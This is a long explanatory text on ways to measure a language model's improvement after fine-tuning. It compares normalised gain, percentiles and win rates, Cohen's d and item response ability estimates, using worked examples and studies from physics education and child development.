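The usual remedy for saturation is to write a harder test, but that takes time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a paper from October 2026, tries to get more information from the existing test. Two models may reach the same correct answer in different ways, and the transcript of each model's work records how. The paper tests whether transcripts of correct answers alone can predict performance on harder questions.

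The study simulated saturation with existing models and benchmarks. For each half-year, it used the previous half-year's models as references and counted an item as saturated if the three strongest all answered it correctly. It used the remaining, harder items to estimate each new model's true ability with an item response model. The prediction methods had access only to transcripts of correct answers to the saturated items and the reference models' known abilities. The main test covered 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

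The most accurate method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and judges which shows more capability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 on the ability scale, compared with about 1.2 for the baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because it ignored the usual improvement from one half-year to the next. In separate analyses by subject, pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

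The method failed badly when models changed the way they worked. When the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025, judging them against models from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other models released in the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error by only about half.

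The experiment compared different models, but this weakness also matters when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change how long a model reasons and how it sets out its work. A judge might mistake a change in style for a change in ability, or miss a real improvement. Pairwise judging could still reveal a difference between two models with perfect scores, but measuring that difference would require a harder test.

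### Dividing the gain

An evaluator who has only the scores can still allow for different starting points by dividing the gain by some other quantity. Relative change divides it by the starting score. Normalised gain divides it by the headroom:

g = (score after − score before) / (ceiling − score before)

The physicist Richard Hake introduced normalised gain in 1998 to compare physics courses. His paper *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class whose average rises from 44% to 63%. The class gains 19 points out of a possible 56, so its normalised gain is 0.34.

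The two models that learned the answers to 100 random questions show why someone might prefer this measure. A gained 50 of the 200 questions it had previously got wrong, and B gained 10 of its 40. Both have a normalised gain of 25%, which matches their equally successful training. Two models have the same normalised gain if training teaches each the same share of what it didn't know. The measure can undervalue a strong model's progress if the questions it gets wrong are harder to learn than the ones a weak model gets wrong.

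For the original gains of A and B, the choice of divisor reverses the comparison, and correcting for guessing changes only the relative figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change, raw scores | 20% | 5.6% |
| Relative change, chance-corrected scores | 40% | 7.7% |
| Normalised gain, raw scores | 20% | 50% |
| Normalised gain, chance-corrected scores | 20% | 50% |

(A's relative change and normalised gain are both 20% on the raw scale only because it started at exactly 50%, where the score and the headroom are equal.)

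The guessing correction does not change normalised gain, or the share of errors removed, because it multiplies both the gain and the headroom by k/(k − 1). This also holds for a ceiling below 100% if the evaluator converts the ceiling with the same formula. It does not hold if the evaluator sets scores below the guessing rate to 0. For example, a model that rises from 20% to 30% on a four-option test has a normalised gain of 12.5%, but this drops to 6.7% if its corrected starting score is set to 0.

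Relative change, by contrast, depends on whether scores are corrected for guessing, because the correction subtracts lucky answers from the starting score. The effect is extreme near the guessing rate. A rise from 26% to 30% on a four-option test is a relative improvement of 15% in raw scores and 400% in corrected scores. A relative improvement on a multiple-choice test therefore means little unless the developer also states the starting score and the number of options.

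AI researchers have their own version of normalised gain, called performance gap recovered. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which asked how well a strong model performs when it learns from a weaker model's imperfect answers. The measure is

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

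If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model it trained scores 70%, and the same strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, the method has recovered half of the gap. Faulty questions matter less when the ceiling is another model's score, because they lower all three scores. The correction for guessing cancels out because the recovered fraction is one difference between scores divided by another.

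The drawback is that the ceiling is now a measurement with its own error. Suppose the three scores are 60%, 62% and 64%, so that the recovered gap is again 50%. If the ceiling model had scored one point higher, the result would be 40%, and one point lower would make it 67%. The starting score also comes from a different model than the one being trained. Performance gap recovered therefore compares ways of training a model rather than measuring how much training changed one model's score.

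### When little room is left

Calculating normalised gain requires knowing the ceiling, and a small error in the ceiling can change a strong model's result a great deal. Suppose that 16 of the 400 questions have wrong answer keys and that a fully capable model would be marked wrong on all of them. The ceiling is then 96%, and B gained 20 of a possible 24 questions rather than 20 of a possible 40.

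| Ceiling | Normalised gain of A | Normalised gain of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% (40 of 200 questions) | 50% (20 of 40) |
| 98% | 21% (40 of 192) | 63% (20 of 32) |
| 96% | 22% (40 of 184) | 83% (20 of 24) |
| 95% | 22% (40 of 180) | 100% (20 of 20) |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 96% takes away 8% of A's headroom and 40% of B's. A's result hardly changes, but B's gain now counts as removing almost all of its removable errors instead of half of its errors. Audits of real benchmarks have found faults in 4% of items, and sometimes in far more, so an evaluator shouldn't assume a ceiling of 100% for a model that starts at 90%.

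Removing the faulty questions from both tests is safer than guessing at a lower ceiling. If neither model had matched the answer key on any of the 16, removing them would leave 384 questions and a ceiling of 100%, and the normalised gains would again be 22% and 83%. In practice, a model that guesses will match some wrong keys by luck, and removing the questions also removes those marks.

Even with a perfect answer key, small differences in score change the normalised gain a lot when the headroom is small. One question is 0.5% of A's original headroom and 2.5% of B's. For a model that starts at 98%, with eight errors left, it is 12.5%, so two lucky answers would add 25 percentage points to the normalised gain. A starting score raised by luck also distorts the normalised gain, because it reduces both the raw gain and the headroom. If luck had raised B's starting score from 90% to 91%, its normalised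 gain would have been 44% instead of 50%.

Physics-education researchers have argued over how serious this instability is. *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains* (Coletta, 2023) replies to a claim by Burkholder and colleagues that the normalised gains of classes follow a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are so frequent in a Cauchy distribution that it has no mean or standard deviation, so comparing average gains would be pointless. A ratio behaves like a Cauchy variable when its denominator often comes close to zero. The denominator of a normalised gain is close to zero for a language model that starts at 98%, but not for a class that starts at 44%.

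The formula also counts a loss as larger than the gain it reverses. If B fell from 95% to 90%, the formula would divide a loss of 5 points by a headroom of 5 points and give −100%, although the rise from 90% to 95% counted as only 50%. A fall from 95% to 80% would give −300%. *Practitioner's guide to social network analysis* (2018), a study of physics students, points out that even class averages can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, which spoils comparisons between classes. It recommends showing the spread of individual gains beside the average rather than rejecting the measure.

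A loss should be divided by the distance from the model's starting score down to the lowest score it could get, rather than by the headroom, which measures how far it could have risen. *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016), describes Marx and Cummings's normalised change, which keeps the usual formula for gains but divides losses by the starting score. By this measure, B's fall from 95% to 90% is a change of −5.3%. On a multiple-choice test, the guessing rate is a more sensible floor than zero. With a guessing rate of 25%, B had 70 points to lose and lost 7.1% of them.

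Safety training makes this choice important. If a model drops from 98% to 96% after training, its normalised gain is −100%, which suggests that the training destroyed the capability, even though the model has kept about 98% of its correct answers. Dividing losses by the starting score is fairer, but the divisor then changes at zero, between losses and gains. B's rise of 5 points counts as 50% and the reverse fall as about 5%, so an evaluator who uses normalised change can't offset gains against losses as if they were in the same unit.

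The problem gets worse when an evaluator averages normalised gains over several benchmarks. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 50% to 60% on one benchmark and lowers it from 98% to 96% on another. The normalised gains are 20% and −100%, which average −40%. If the evaluator averages the scores first, they rise from 74% to 78%, a normalised gain of 15%, so the order of the steps determines whether the model appears to have improved or got worse.

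Physics education researchers commonly calculate a class's normalised gain in one of two ways. McKagan and colleagues note that Hake's definition uses class averages, but that many researchers average the students' individual gains instead, and that most papers don't state which method they used. The results usually differ little in large classes, because most students start far below the ceiling. But a suite of AI benchmarks may include several on which the model already scores close to 100%, and those would dominate an average of normalised gains.

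### The argument over high starters

Hake adopted normalised gain because it seemed to remove the influence of the starting score. Across his 62 physics courses, normalised gain had a correlation of only +0.02 with the average score before teaching. It also separated teaching methods, with every course based on traditional lectures below 0.3 and most courses with more active teaching between 0.3 and 0.7. If the measure worked as well for language models, an evaluator could compare A's gain with B's and ignore their starting scores.

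Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, tested this on a larger set of courses, covering 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 institutions in the United States. The students took concept inventories, which are tests of basic scientific ideas, before and after courses in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics. One of the two scores was missing for 42% of the students, so the researchers estimated it statistically. For each course they calculated the normalised gain from the class averages, and Cohen's d using the combined standard deviation of the students' scores before and after.

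Normalised gain correlated with the starting average at 0.43, so courses whose students started higher tended to have larger normalised gains. Cohen's d correlated with the starting average at −0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two measures correlated with each other at 0.75, and most of their disagreement disappeared once the analysis accounted for starting averages.

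Nissen and colleagues then compared men and women within 43 courses. Men started with the higher average in 41 of them. Men also gained more in 33 courses when measured by normalised gain, but in only 22 when measured by Cohen's d (the discussion section of the preprint gives 23). The researchers concluded that normalised gain favours groups that start with higher scores, and recommended against using it in any form. They warned that it could make teaching look unfair to women where it wasn't, and make instructors look ineffective because their students arrived less prepared.

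Arithmetic explains much of this. If one group starts at 40% and another at 60%, and both gain 10 points, their normalised gains are 17% and 25%. If their scores were equally spread, both groups would have the same d. In these courses, the raw gain was almost unrelated to the starting average, with a correlation of 0.11, so dividing it by the room left tends to give larger normalised gains to groups that started higher.

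The weak relation between raw gain and starting average is harder to interpret. The ceiling may have been too far away to limit anyone's gain, in which case dividing by the headroom corrected a problem that didn't exist. Or better-prepared students may have learned more while the ceiling hid part of their progress, in which case their larger normalised gains reflected a real difference in learning. Nissen and colleagues themselves point out that prior achievement strongly predicts later achievement, which gives the second explanation some support. If students who start higher do learn more, a good measure of learning should correlate with the starting score, so the near-zero correlation of Cohen's d doesn't prove that it is fair.

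Coletta and Steinert (2020) defend normalised gain on similar grounds. They argue that it appears biased only when students' general ability is left out of the analysis. Students who reason well tend to start higher and to learn more from the same teaching. In five data sets, including one that Nissen and colleagues had cited, Coletta and Steinert found no bias from the starting score. They consider Cohen's d less informative than normalised gain about how effective the teaching was.

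Although they defend normalised gain, they advise researchers to consider it together with scores on a reasoning test or the SAT, the American university admission test, because students' abilities may affect the gain more than the teaching does. If so, normalised gain alone can't show which course taught better, which is what Hake intended it to show.

Replacing normalised gain with Cohen's d doesn't remove the effect of who is being tested. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found in 197 education studies that standardised effects reflect the test and the sample as much as real learning. In *Beyond normalized gain*, Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024) studied 4,409 students who took the same physics course at one university over nine years. Better-prepared students tended to take it in spring, and both normalised gain and Cohen's d were higher in those semesters.

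Christman and colleagues propose plotting every student's final score against their starting score and drawing a curve through the points. The curve predicts the final score for any starting score, so an evaluator can use it to compare two courses at the same starting level. The same method could work for fine-tuning if enough models with different starting scores had been through each fine-tuning method. The evaluator would then compare B's 50% with the results of other models that started near 90%, and A's 20% with the results of those that started near 50%. With only A and B, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the starting point.

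## Scores relative to a reference group

Comparing model B with other models that started near 90% is one way to use a reference group. A norm-referenced score always uses one, because it gives a test-taker's position within a group instead of the number of questions it got right. The score can therefore change if either the model's answers or the group changes.

### Percentiles, z-scores and win rates

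A percentile is the percentage of the group that scored lower, so a model that outscores 45 of 50 others is at the 90th percentile. Some test-makers also count the members who got the same score.

A z-score is the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

z = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Publishers of clinical tests often multiply the z-score by a constant and add another, which avoids negative numbers. A T-score, for example, is 50 + 10z.

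A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. A comparison may use the two models' benchmark scores, or a judge may pick the better of their two answers.

Suppose a reference group's scores on the 400-item test are normally distributed with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Before training, model A scores 50%, which is 1.33 standard deviations below the mean and higher than about 9% of the group. After training, it scores 60%, which is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean and at about the 25th percentile. Model B goes from 1.33 standard deviations above the mean to 1.67 above it, or from the 91st percentile to the 95th. A rises 16 percentile points and B rises 4, while their z-scores rise by 0.67 and 0.33.

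The z-scores keep the two-to-one ratio of the raw gains because the formula is linear. Percentiles don't. Most of the group scores near 70%, so a model moving towards 70% passes many others, while a model moving from 90% to 95% passes few. (The normal curve is an approximation here, since it puts about 2% of the group above 100%.)

### When the group changes

The same four raw scores look quite different against a weaker or a stronger group.

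| Reference group | Percentile of A | Percentile of B | Rise in z, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 50, standard deviation 15 | 50 to 75 | 99.6 to 99.9 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Mean 70, standard deviation 15 | 9 to 25 | 91 to 95 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Mean 85, standard deviation 5 | below 0.1 both times | 84 to 98 | 2.00 and 1.00 |

Relative to the strongest group, A's 40 extra correct answers barely raise its percentile rank, while B's rank rises by 14 points. Both models' z-score gains triple, but only because the scores in that group are closer together.

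The group can also change between the two tests. Leaderboards keep adding models, and the new ones tend to be stronger. If the group's mean rose from 70% to 80% while A and B were in training, and the standard deviation stayed at 15, A would stay at the 9th percentile. B would fall from the 91st to the 84th despite getting 20 more questions right. An unchanged model that scored 70% both times would drop from the 50th percentile to the 25th.

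An evaluator can prevent this by comparing both results with the same frozen list of models. The group mean then cancels out, and the gain in z is the raw gain divided by a constant. The table shows how much the choice of list still matters.

### Why HELM stopped ranking by win rate

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University. Its early versions ranked models by mean win rate. For each model, HELM calculated the share of other models it beat on each benchmark, then averaged those shares across the benchmarks. The method treats each benchmark as one voter in a variant of the Borda count, a voting system in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

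*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of HELM with 37 models and 16 main groups of tests. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a weaker model.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Model P beats model R on three of five benchmarks, so P's win rate is 60% and R's is 40%. R's developer then fine-tunes it into model Q, which scores slightly higher than R on all five benchmarks but still loses to P on the same three. If Q replaces R on the leaderboard, Q's win rate is 40% and the training appears to have had no effect. If R stays on the leaderboard beside Q, Q beats R on all five benchmarks and P on two, which makes 7 wins out of 10. Q now leads P by 70% to 60%, and its apparent gain of 30 percentage points comes entirely from beating its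 own earlier version.

Perlitz and colleagues expect such reversals, because developers commonly release a model in several sizes, and the largest usually beats the smaller ones at everything. They add that someone could deliberately push a model to the top by entering many slightly worse copies of it.

In March 2025, HELM switched from the mean win rate to the mean score for a new leaderboard covering 22 models and five benchmarks. Xu, Mai and Liang give two reasons in *HELM Capabilities*. The mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, and it is sensitive to small score differences that reverse the order of two models. With 21 rivals and five benchmarks, passing one rival on one benchmark adds about 1 point to the mean win rate, however large the margin. If ten rivals scored within one point of each other on a benchmark, a one-point gain there could move a model past all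 ten, adding almost 10 points to its mean win rate but 0.2 points to its mean score.

The mean score needs a common scale, so HELM converts WildBench scores to a range from 0 to 1. WildBench tests conversation, and other language models grade the responses from 1 to 10. The other four benchmarks already report the proportion of correct answers. HELM doesn't correct these proportions for guessing, so the average still combines tests on which guessing earns different scores.

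Averaging scores also lets a benchmark with large gaps between models count for more. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first results with 0.679, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Xu and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to a high score on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Other models came first on each of the remaining four benchmarks. Whether one big lead should outweigh several narrow defeats is debatable, but the mean score is clearly better for measuring a gain, because adding or removing other models can't change it.

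Perlitz and colleagues note that comparisons are useful when people can say which of two answers they prefer more easily than they can score either one. In such cases, a developer can have judges compare the fine-tuned model's answers directly with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the judges have no overall preference, and new models on a leaderboard don't affect this rate.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

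The best-known dispute over an AI system's percentile began in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* put GPT-4 around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. The earlier GPT-3.5 scored 213, which the report put around the bottom 10%.

Eric Martínez examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that a score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile based on figures from the February exam in Illinois. But many February test-takers failed the exam the previous July, and they score well below the usual candidate. Martínez estimated the percentile of the same score in other groups.

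| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in July | below 69th percentile | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

He also reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but questioned how the essays were graded, and therefore the 298 itself. The fall from the 90th percentile to the 48th comes from comparing the same 298 with a different group, so it doesn't depend on that objection.

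The choice of group also affects the measured improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI's figures imply a rise of about 80 percentile places from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-3.5's score of 213 would not pass in any state, so it would rank at the very bottom of the people who passed, and the rise among them would be about 48 places. The passing group suits claims about how a model compares with qualified lawyers, and first-time candidates suit claims about how hard the exam is for a newly trained lawyer. The February group does not seem to be the right choice for any question.

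### Children who improve and fall behind

A changing reference group is familiar to clinicians who test children. Test publishers convert a child's raw score into a standard score by comparing it with the scores of typical children of the same age. At the second test, the child is compared with an older age group than at the first, and that group scores higher.

In *Comparing ability and norm-referenced scores as clinical trial outcomes for neurodevelopmental disabilities*, Farmer, Thurm and colleagues (2023) point out that a falling norm-referenced score can mean that a child lost skills, stayed the same, or improved more slowly than other children. *Theta Power at 10 Months of Age Predicts Developmental Change in Language*, which followed infants to age three, includes the same warning about its language T-scores, and its raw scores show that the children's language improved overall.

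Results from the fourth edition of the Bayley Scales, a test of early development, show how far raw and scaled scores can diverge. In *Promoting agency and communication through powered mobility*, Gijbels, Ingraham and colleagues (2026) gave ten toddlers with motor disabilities 12 play sessions in a small powered vehicle that they steered with a joystick. The children were roughly two to four months older at the second test than at the first.

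| Bayley scale | Average change, raw score | Average change, scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | +18.50 | +1.40 |
| Understanding language | +8.20 | +0.90 |
| Producing language | +2.60 | −0.30 |
| Fine motor | +7.00 | 0.00 |
| Gross motor | +4.50 | +0.20 |
| Adaptive behaviour | +2.91 | +0.13 |
| Social-emotional | +11.50 | −0.13 |

Five of the seven raw gains were statistically significant, but only two of the scaled gains were, those in cognition and understanding language. On the social-emotional scale, the children gained 11.5 raw points but fell very slightly relative to the norms. With ten children and 14 one-sided tests, the individual results are fragile, and Gijbels and colleagues call them exploratory. They report both kinds of score, reasoning that raw gains reflect real progress and that children with developmental delays tend to get low scaled scores.

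Logan, Sloane and colleagues (2023), in *Powered Mobility Device Use and Developmental Change of Young Children*, expected the same divergence and analysed only raw changes. They compared 11 children who used a powered mobility device a lot with 12 who used it less. The median raw gain in understanding language was 4 points for the heavy users and 0 for the light users. But families decided how much to use the device, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

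In *Sensitivity and Expected Change of Commonly Used Social Communication Measures*, Sterrett and Pizzano (2025) pooled a much larger body of evidence, from 203 articles on young autistic children. Some studies reported standard scores, and others reported age equivalents, which give the age at which a typical child gets the same raw score. Sterrett and Pizzano expressed every change as a standardised effect size.

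| Measure | Standard scores | Age equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Vineland Communication | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Vineland Socialization | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mullen Expressive Language | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The change in standard scores was about half the change in age equivalents on all three measures, although the difference for Socialization was not statistically significant. Five further effect sizes for Vineland Communication came from raw scores and averaged 0.71.

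These comparisons are between studies of different children, and studies that use age equivalents may also differ in other respects, such as their length or the treatment provided. The averages therefore don't show that converting one child's result would halve the gain. However, they do differ in the direction that would be expected arithmetically when children improve more slowly than their peers, and Sterrett and Pizzano recommend reporting both scores where possible. On another language test, the Reynell scales, improvements were smaller in longer studies, and the researchers suggest that the children were not keeping up with the norms.

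### Scores at the edge of the norms

Norm-referenced scores have another weakness for test-takers far from the group's average. Farmer and colleagues measured the effect of this weakness by simulating clinical trials with the Vineland scales, an interview in which a parent or carer describes what a child can do in daily life. The Vineland's norm-referenced score has a mean of 15, a standard deviation of 3 and a minimum of 1. The Vineland also provides an ability score, which comes from an item response model and doesn't compare the child with others of the same age.

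Each simulated trial randomly assigned 24 children to a treatment or a placebo. The treatment raised ability by 0.8 standard deviations over six months. The researchers ran each scenario 5,000 times and counted how often a statistical test detected the effect. With ability scores, the median detection rate was 85% or 86% at every level of impairment, but with norm-referenced scores it depended on how far below average the children started.

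| Starting level below the average (standard deviations) | Detected, ages 3 to 6 | Detected, ages 12 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 83% |
| 3 | 77% | 79% |
| 4 | 73% | 72% |
| 5 | 24% | 9% |

Many of the most impaired children got the minimum score both before and after treatment, so their scores didn't show their improvement. In one scenario, 93% of the simulated trials had at least one group in which every child was at the minimum. The lowest possible score on most other developmental tests is three or four standard deviations below the average, so those tests would also fail to show improvement in some less impaired children.

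The simulation somewhat favours ability scores, because the researchers added the treatment effect on the ability scale and then used the publisher's tables to convert the results to norm-referenced scores. It can't determine which scale describes development better, but it does show that a real improvement of fixed size can become almost undetectable after conversion to norms. Model A has the same problem when compared with the group whose mean is 85%, because both of its scores are below the lowest percentile a norms table would include.

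Published percentiles often don't distinguish between scores below the first percentile. Faber, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments*, tested 96 hospital patients and found that the test manuals often gave a result only as "less than" the first percentile. They entered 0.5 in those 47 cases. This is reasonable for a single test, but a patient who improved within the lowest 1% would show no change.

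### What norms are good for

A raw score doesn't show what is usual. Faber and colleagues give the example of 18 correct answers out of 36 on a reasoning test. Age, education and sex are all related to scores on such tests, so this score would probably indicate low ability in a young, well-educated woman and higher ability in an old man with little schooling. A clinician needs the norms to decide whether a patient's result is abnormal.

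Norms can also show whether progress is faster than expected. *Standardizing test scores for a target population* describes a free calculator that converts a British child's raw score on any of six language tests into a standard score for the child's age. Its makers weighted their sample to represent all pupils in mainstream UK schools, so that a therapist can tell when a child has progressed more than expected. Leaderboards have no such target population and contain whichever models someone decided to test, often including several versions of the same one. A model's percentile therefore describes its standing on that list more than its standing in any wider population of models.

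In the study of toddlers, the norms partly made up for the lack of a control group. Children learn a lot in three months without treatment, so the raw gain of 7 points in fine motor skill might be ordinary growth, which is consistent with the unchanged scaled score. The rise of 1.40 in the cognitive scaled score is better evidence for the treatment, because typical growth wouldn't produce it. The evidence is still weak, since children with motor disabilities may develop on a different timetable from the children in the norms.

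This argument mostly doesn't carry over to language models. A model doesn't change between two tests if its weights stay fixed, so its first score shows how it would have scored without the training, apart from random variation. An evaluator doesn't need norms to tell that A improved by 10 points. Norms are useful for judging whether 10 points is a lot, but they need to be based on other models' gains rather than their scores. If 50 similar models had been through the same fine-tuning and 45 had gained less than 10 points, A's gain would be at the 90th percentile.

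### Which standard deviation to divide by

Cohen's d also depends on a group, because its standard deviation must be calculated from a set of values. In the physics courses, those values were the students' scores, but there is no equivalent group when one language model is tested twice. An evaluator could instead use the spread between models, the spread of the marks on individual items, the spread of the changes in those marks, or the spread between repeated training runs.

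Suppose the developers measure the spread between training runs by repeating each fine-tuning many times with different random settings. The standard deviation of the final scores is 2 points for A and 0.5 points for B. The other figures follow from the numbers already given.

| Source of the standard deviation | Size for A and B (points) | Effect size of A | Effect size of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of models in the first reference group | 15 and 15 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
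| Marks on individual items before training | 50 and 30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Changes in the marks on individual items | 44 and 28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Final scores of repeated training runs | 2 and 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A's gain of 10 points is therefore small, medium or very large, depending on the row. In the last row, B's effect is twice as large as A's.

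Each row measures something different. Dividing the gain by the spread between models shows how large it is compared with the usual differences among them. The result equals the rise in z, so it changes with the reference group in the same way.

An effect size that divides the score change by the spread of the item marks before training only stretches the scale near the ends, because the starting score alone determines that spread. Dividing by the spread of the item changes is more informative, because that spread depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If A had made its net gain of 40 questions without losing any, its effect size would have been 0.33 instead of 0.23.

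The spread between training runs shows how consistently the method produces its gain. B's effect size of 10 means that repeating the training would almost always give a similar improvement. It doesn't mean that B learned a great deal, because even a gain of half a point could produce a large effect size if the runs were nearly identical.

Even after choosing a source, researchers may have to estimate the standard deviation indirectly. For the simulated trials, Farmer and colleagues derived it from the test's standard error of measurement (the typical random error in one child's score) and its reliability r, the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error:

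standard deviation = standard error of measurement / √(1 − r)

With a standard error of 3 points and a reliability of 0.91, the standard deviation is 10 points, and an effect of 0.8 is a gain of 8 points. If the reliability were 0.84, the standard deviation would be 7.5 points and the same effect would be a gain of 6 points. Farmer and colleagues set the effect at 0.8 standard deviations because no data existed on how large a change in ability would matter to a patient. They acknowledge that the real threshold could be different and that their estimates may be too high or too low.

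## Ability estimates from item response models

A raw score depends on how hard the questions are, and a percentile depends on which other language models took the test. Psychologists developed item response models to estimate a test-taker's ability separately from the difficulty of the test. These models place each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability on the same scale, so an evaluator can compare two language models that answered different questions. The ability scores in Farmer and colleagues' simulated trials came from an item response model.

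### The curve for one item

In the common two-parameter version, the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a test-taker has a 73% chance of answering correctly if their ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, and an 88% chance if it is two units above. The graph of P against ability is a logistic curve, steepest where ability equals difficulty and nearly flat at both ends.

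Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

In a logistic item response model, one more unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a right answer wherever the test-taker starts, but the gain in percentage points depends on the starting point. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a right answer. With a discrimination of 1, the slope is 0.25 at 50% correct and 0.0475 at 95%, so a rise of 0.1 in ability adds about 2.5 points to a score of 50% and a little under half a point to a score of 95%.

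On multiple-choice tests, a third parameter often sets a floor for guessing. With a floor of 25%, the slope is 0.167 at 50% correct and 0.047 at 95%, so the ratio of the two slopes is 3.6, compared with about five without the floor.

### From answers to an ability

The evaluator estimates the model's ability, θ, from its answers, usually by maximum likelihood. For each possible value of θ, a program multiplies the probabilities of the model's answers, using P for each right answer and 1 − P for each wrong one. The estimate is the θ with the largest product. If every item has the same discrimination, this is also the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number.

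If all 400 items on the test that models A and B took had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, with no guessing, the gains in ability would equal the gains in log-odds, 0.41 for A and 0.75 for B. If 200 items were instead easy (b = −2) and 200 were hard (b = 2), the same total scores would give different ability estimates.

| | Easy items right (expected) | Hard items right (expected) | Total | Estimated ability |
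|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 176 | 24 | 200 | 0.00 |
| A after | 190 | 50 | 240 | 0.91 |
| B before | 199 | 161 | 360 | 3.41 |
| B after | 200 | 180 | 380 | 4.22 |

A now gains 0.91 and B gains 0.81, so A has improved more. At the start, A was near the top of the curve on the easy items and near the bottom on the hard ones. The curve is shallow in both places, so each extra right answer required a larger gain in ability than it would have on a test of medium-difficulty items. Log-odds calculated from the total score can't reflect this, because the total doesn't account for the items' difficulties.

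When discriminations differ, they act as weights, so a right answer on an item with a discrimination of 2 counts twice as much as one on an item with a discrimination of 1. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a two-parameter model to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, using the records of 6,544 language models. The average discrimination was 1.93 in high school government and politics but only 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items had a discrimination of zero. Because those 121 items have no influence on the ability estimate, fine-tuning could teach a model to answer all of them correctly, adding dozens of points to its raw score, without changing its estimated ability.

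A perfect paper has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Every factor in the product is then a P, and every P keeps rising as θ rises, so a higher ability always explains the answers better. If B had finished with 400 out of 400, its estimated gain would be infinite. (A paper with no right answers has the same problem in the other direction.)

Evaluators need an added assumption to get a finite ability estimate from a perfect score. One option is to assume in advance that abilities follow a bell curve. If all 400 items have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and the curve is centred on 0, a perfect score gets an estimate of 4.5 if the curve's standard deviation is 1 and 5.6 if it is 2. Another option is to lower the perfect score slightly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices that needed a capability estimate for each model, changed scores of exactly 100%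 to 99.9%. That gives log-odds of 6.9, whereas 99.95% would have given 7.6. With either method, the size of a gain that ends in a perfect score depends on a number the evaluator chose.

The zero point and the unit are conventions too. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the discriminations leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, and therefore every predicted answer. Takayama and Shimizu set the average ability of their main group of language models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Since 0 is the group's average, it makes no sense to say that a model's ability has doubled. Shifting or rescaling the abilities does, however, preserve the ratio of two gains.

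### Scoring a fine-tuned model

To measure a gain in ability, an evaluator first estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many other models, a step called calibration. The evaluator then holds those values fixed, estimates the abilities of the original and fine-tuned models from their own answers, and subtracts the original model's estimate from the fine-tuned model's.

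Both the original and the fine-tuned model should stay out of the calibration. If the fine-tuned model is one of only 20 models in it, the items it has just learned will look easier than they are, and its correct answers on them will raise its ability estimate less. Including more models makes the item values more precise, but running the same model again doesn't help much because it adds no new test-taker. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item values shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models. The error in an ability estimate shrank with the square root of the number of items.

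The last step is to check the fit by comparing the answers with what the item response model predicts at the estimated ability. After training, model A should get about 190 of the easy items and 50 of the hard ones right. Suppose it got 170 and 70. Its total would still be 240 and its estimated ability 0.91, but each count would be 20 away from the prediction, when chance would typically shift them by only about 3 and 6. A single ability can't describe such a model, and the evaluator would do better to report the easy and hard items separately.

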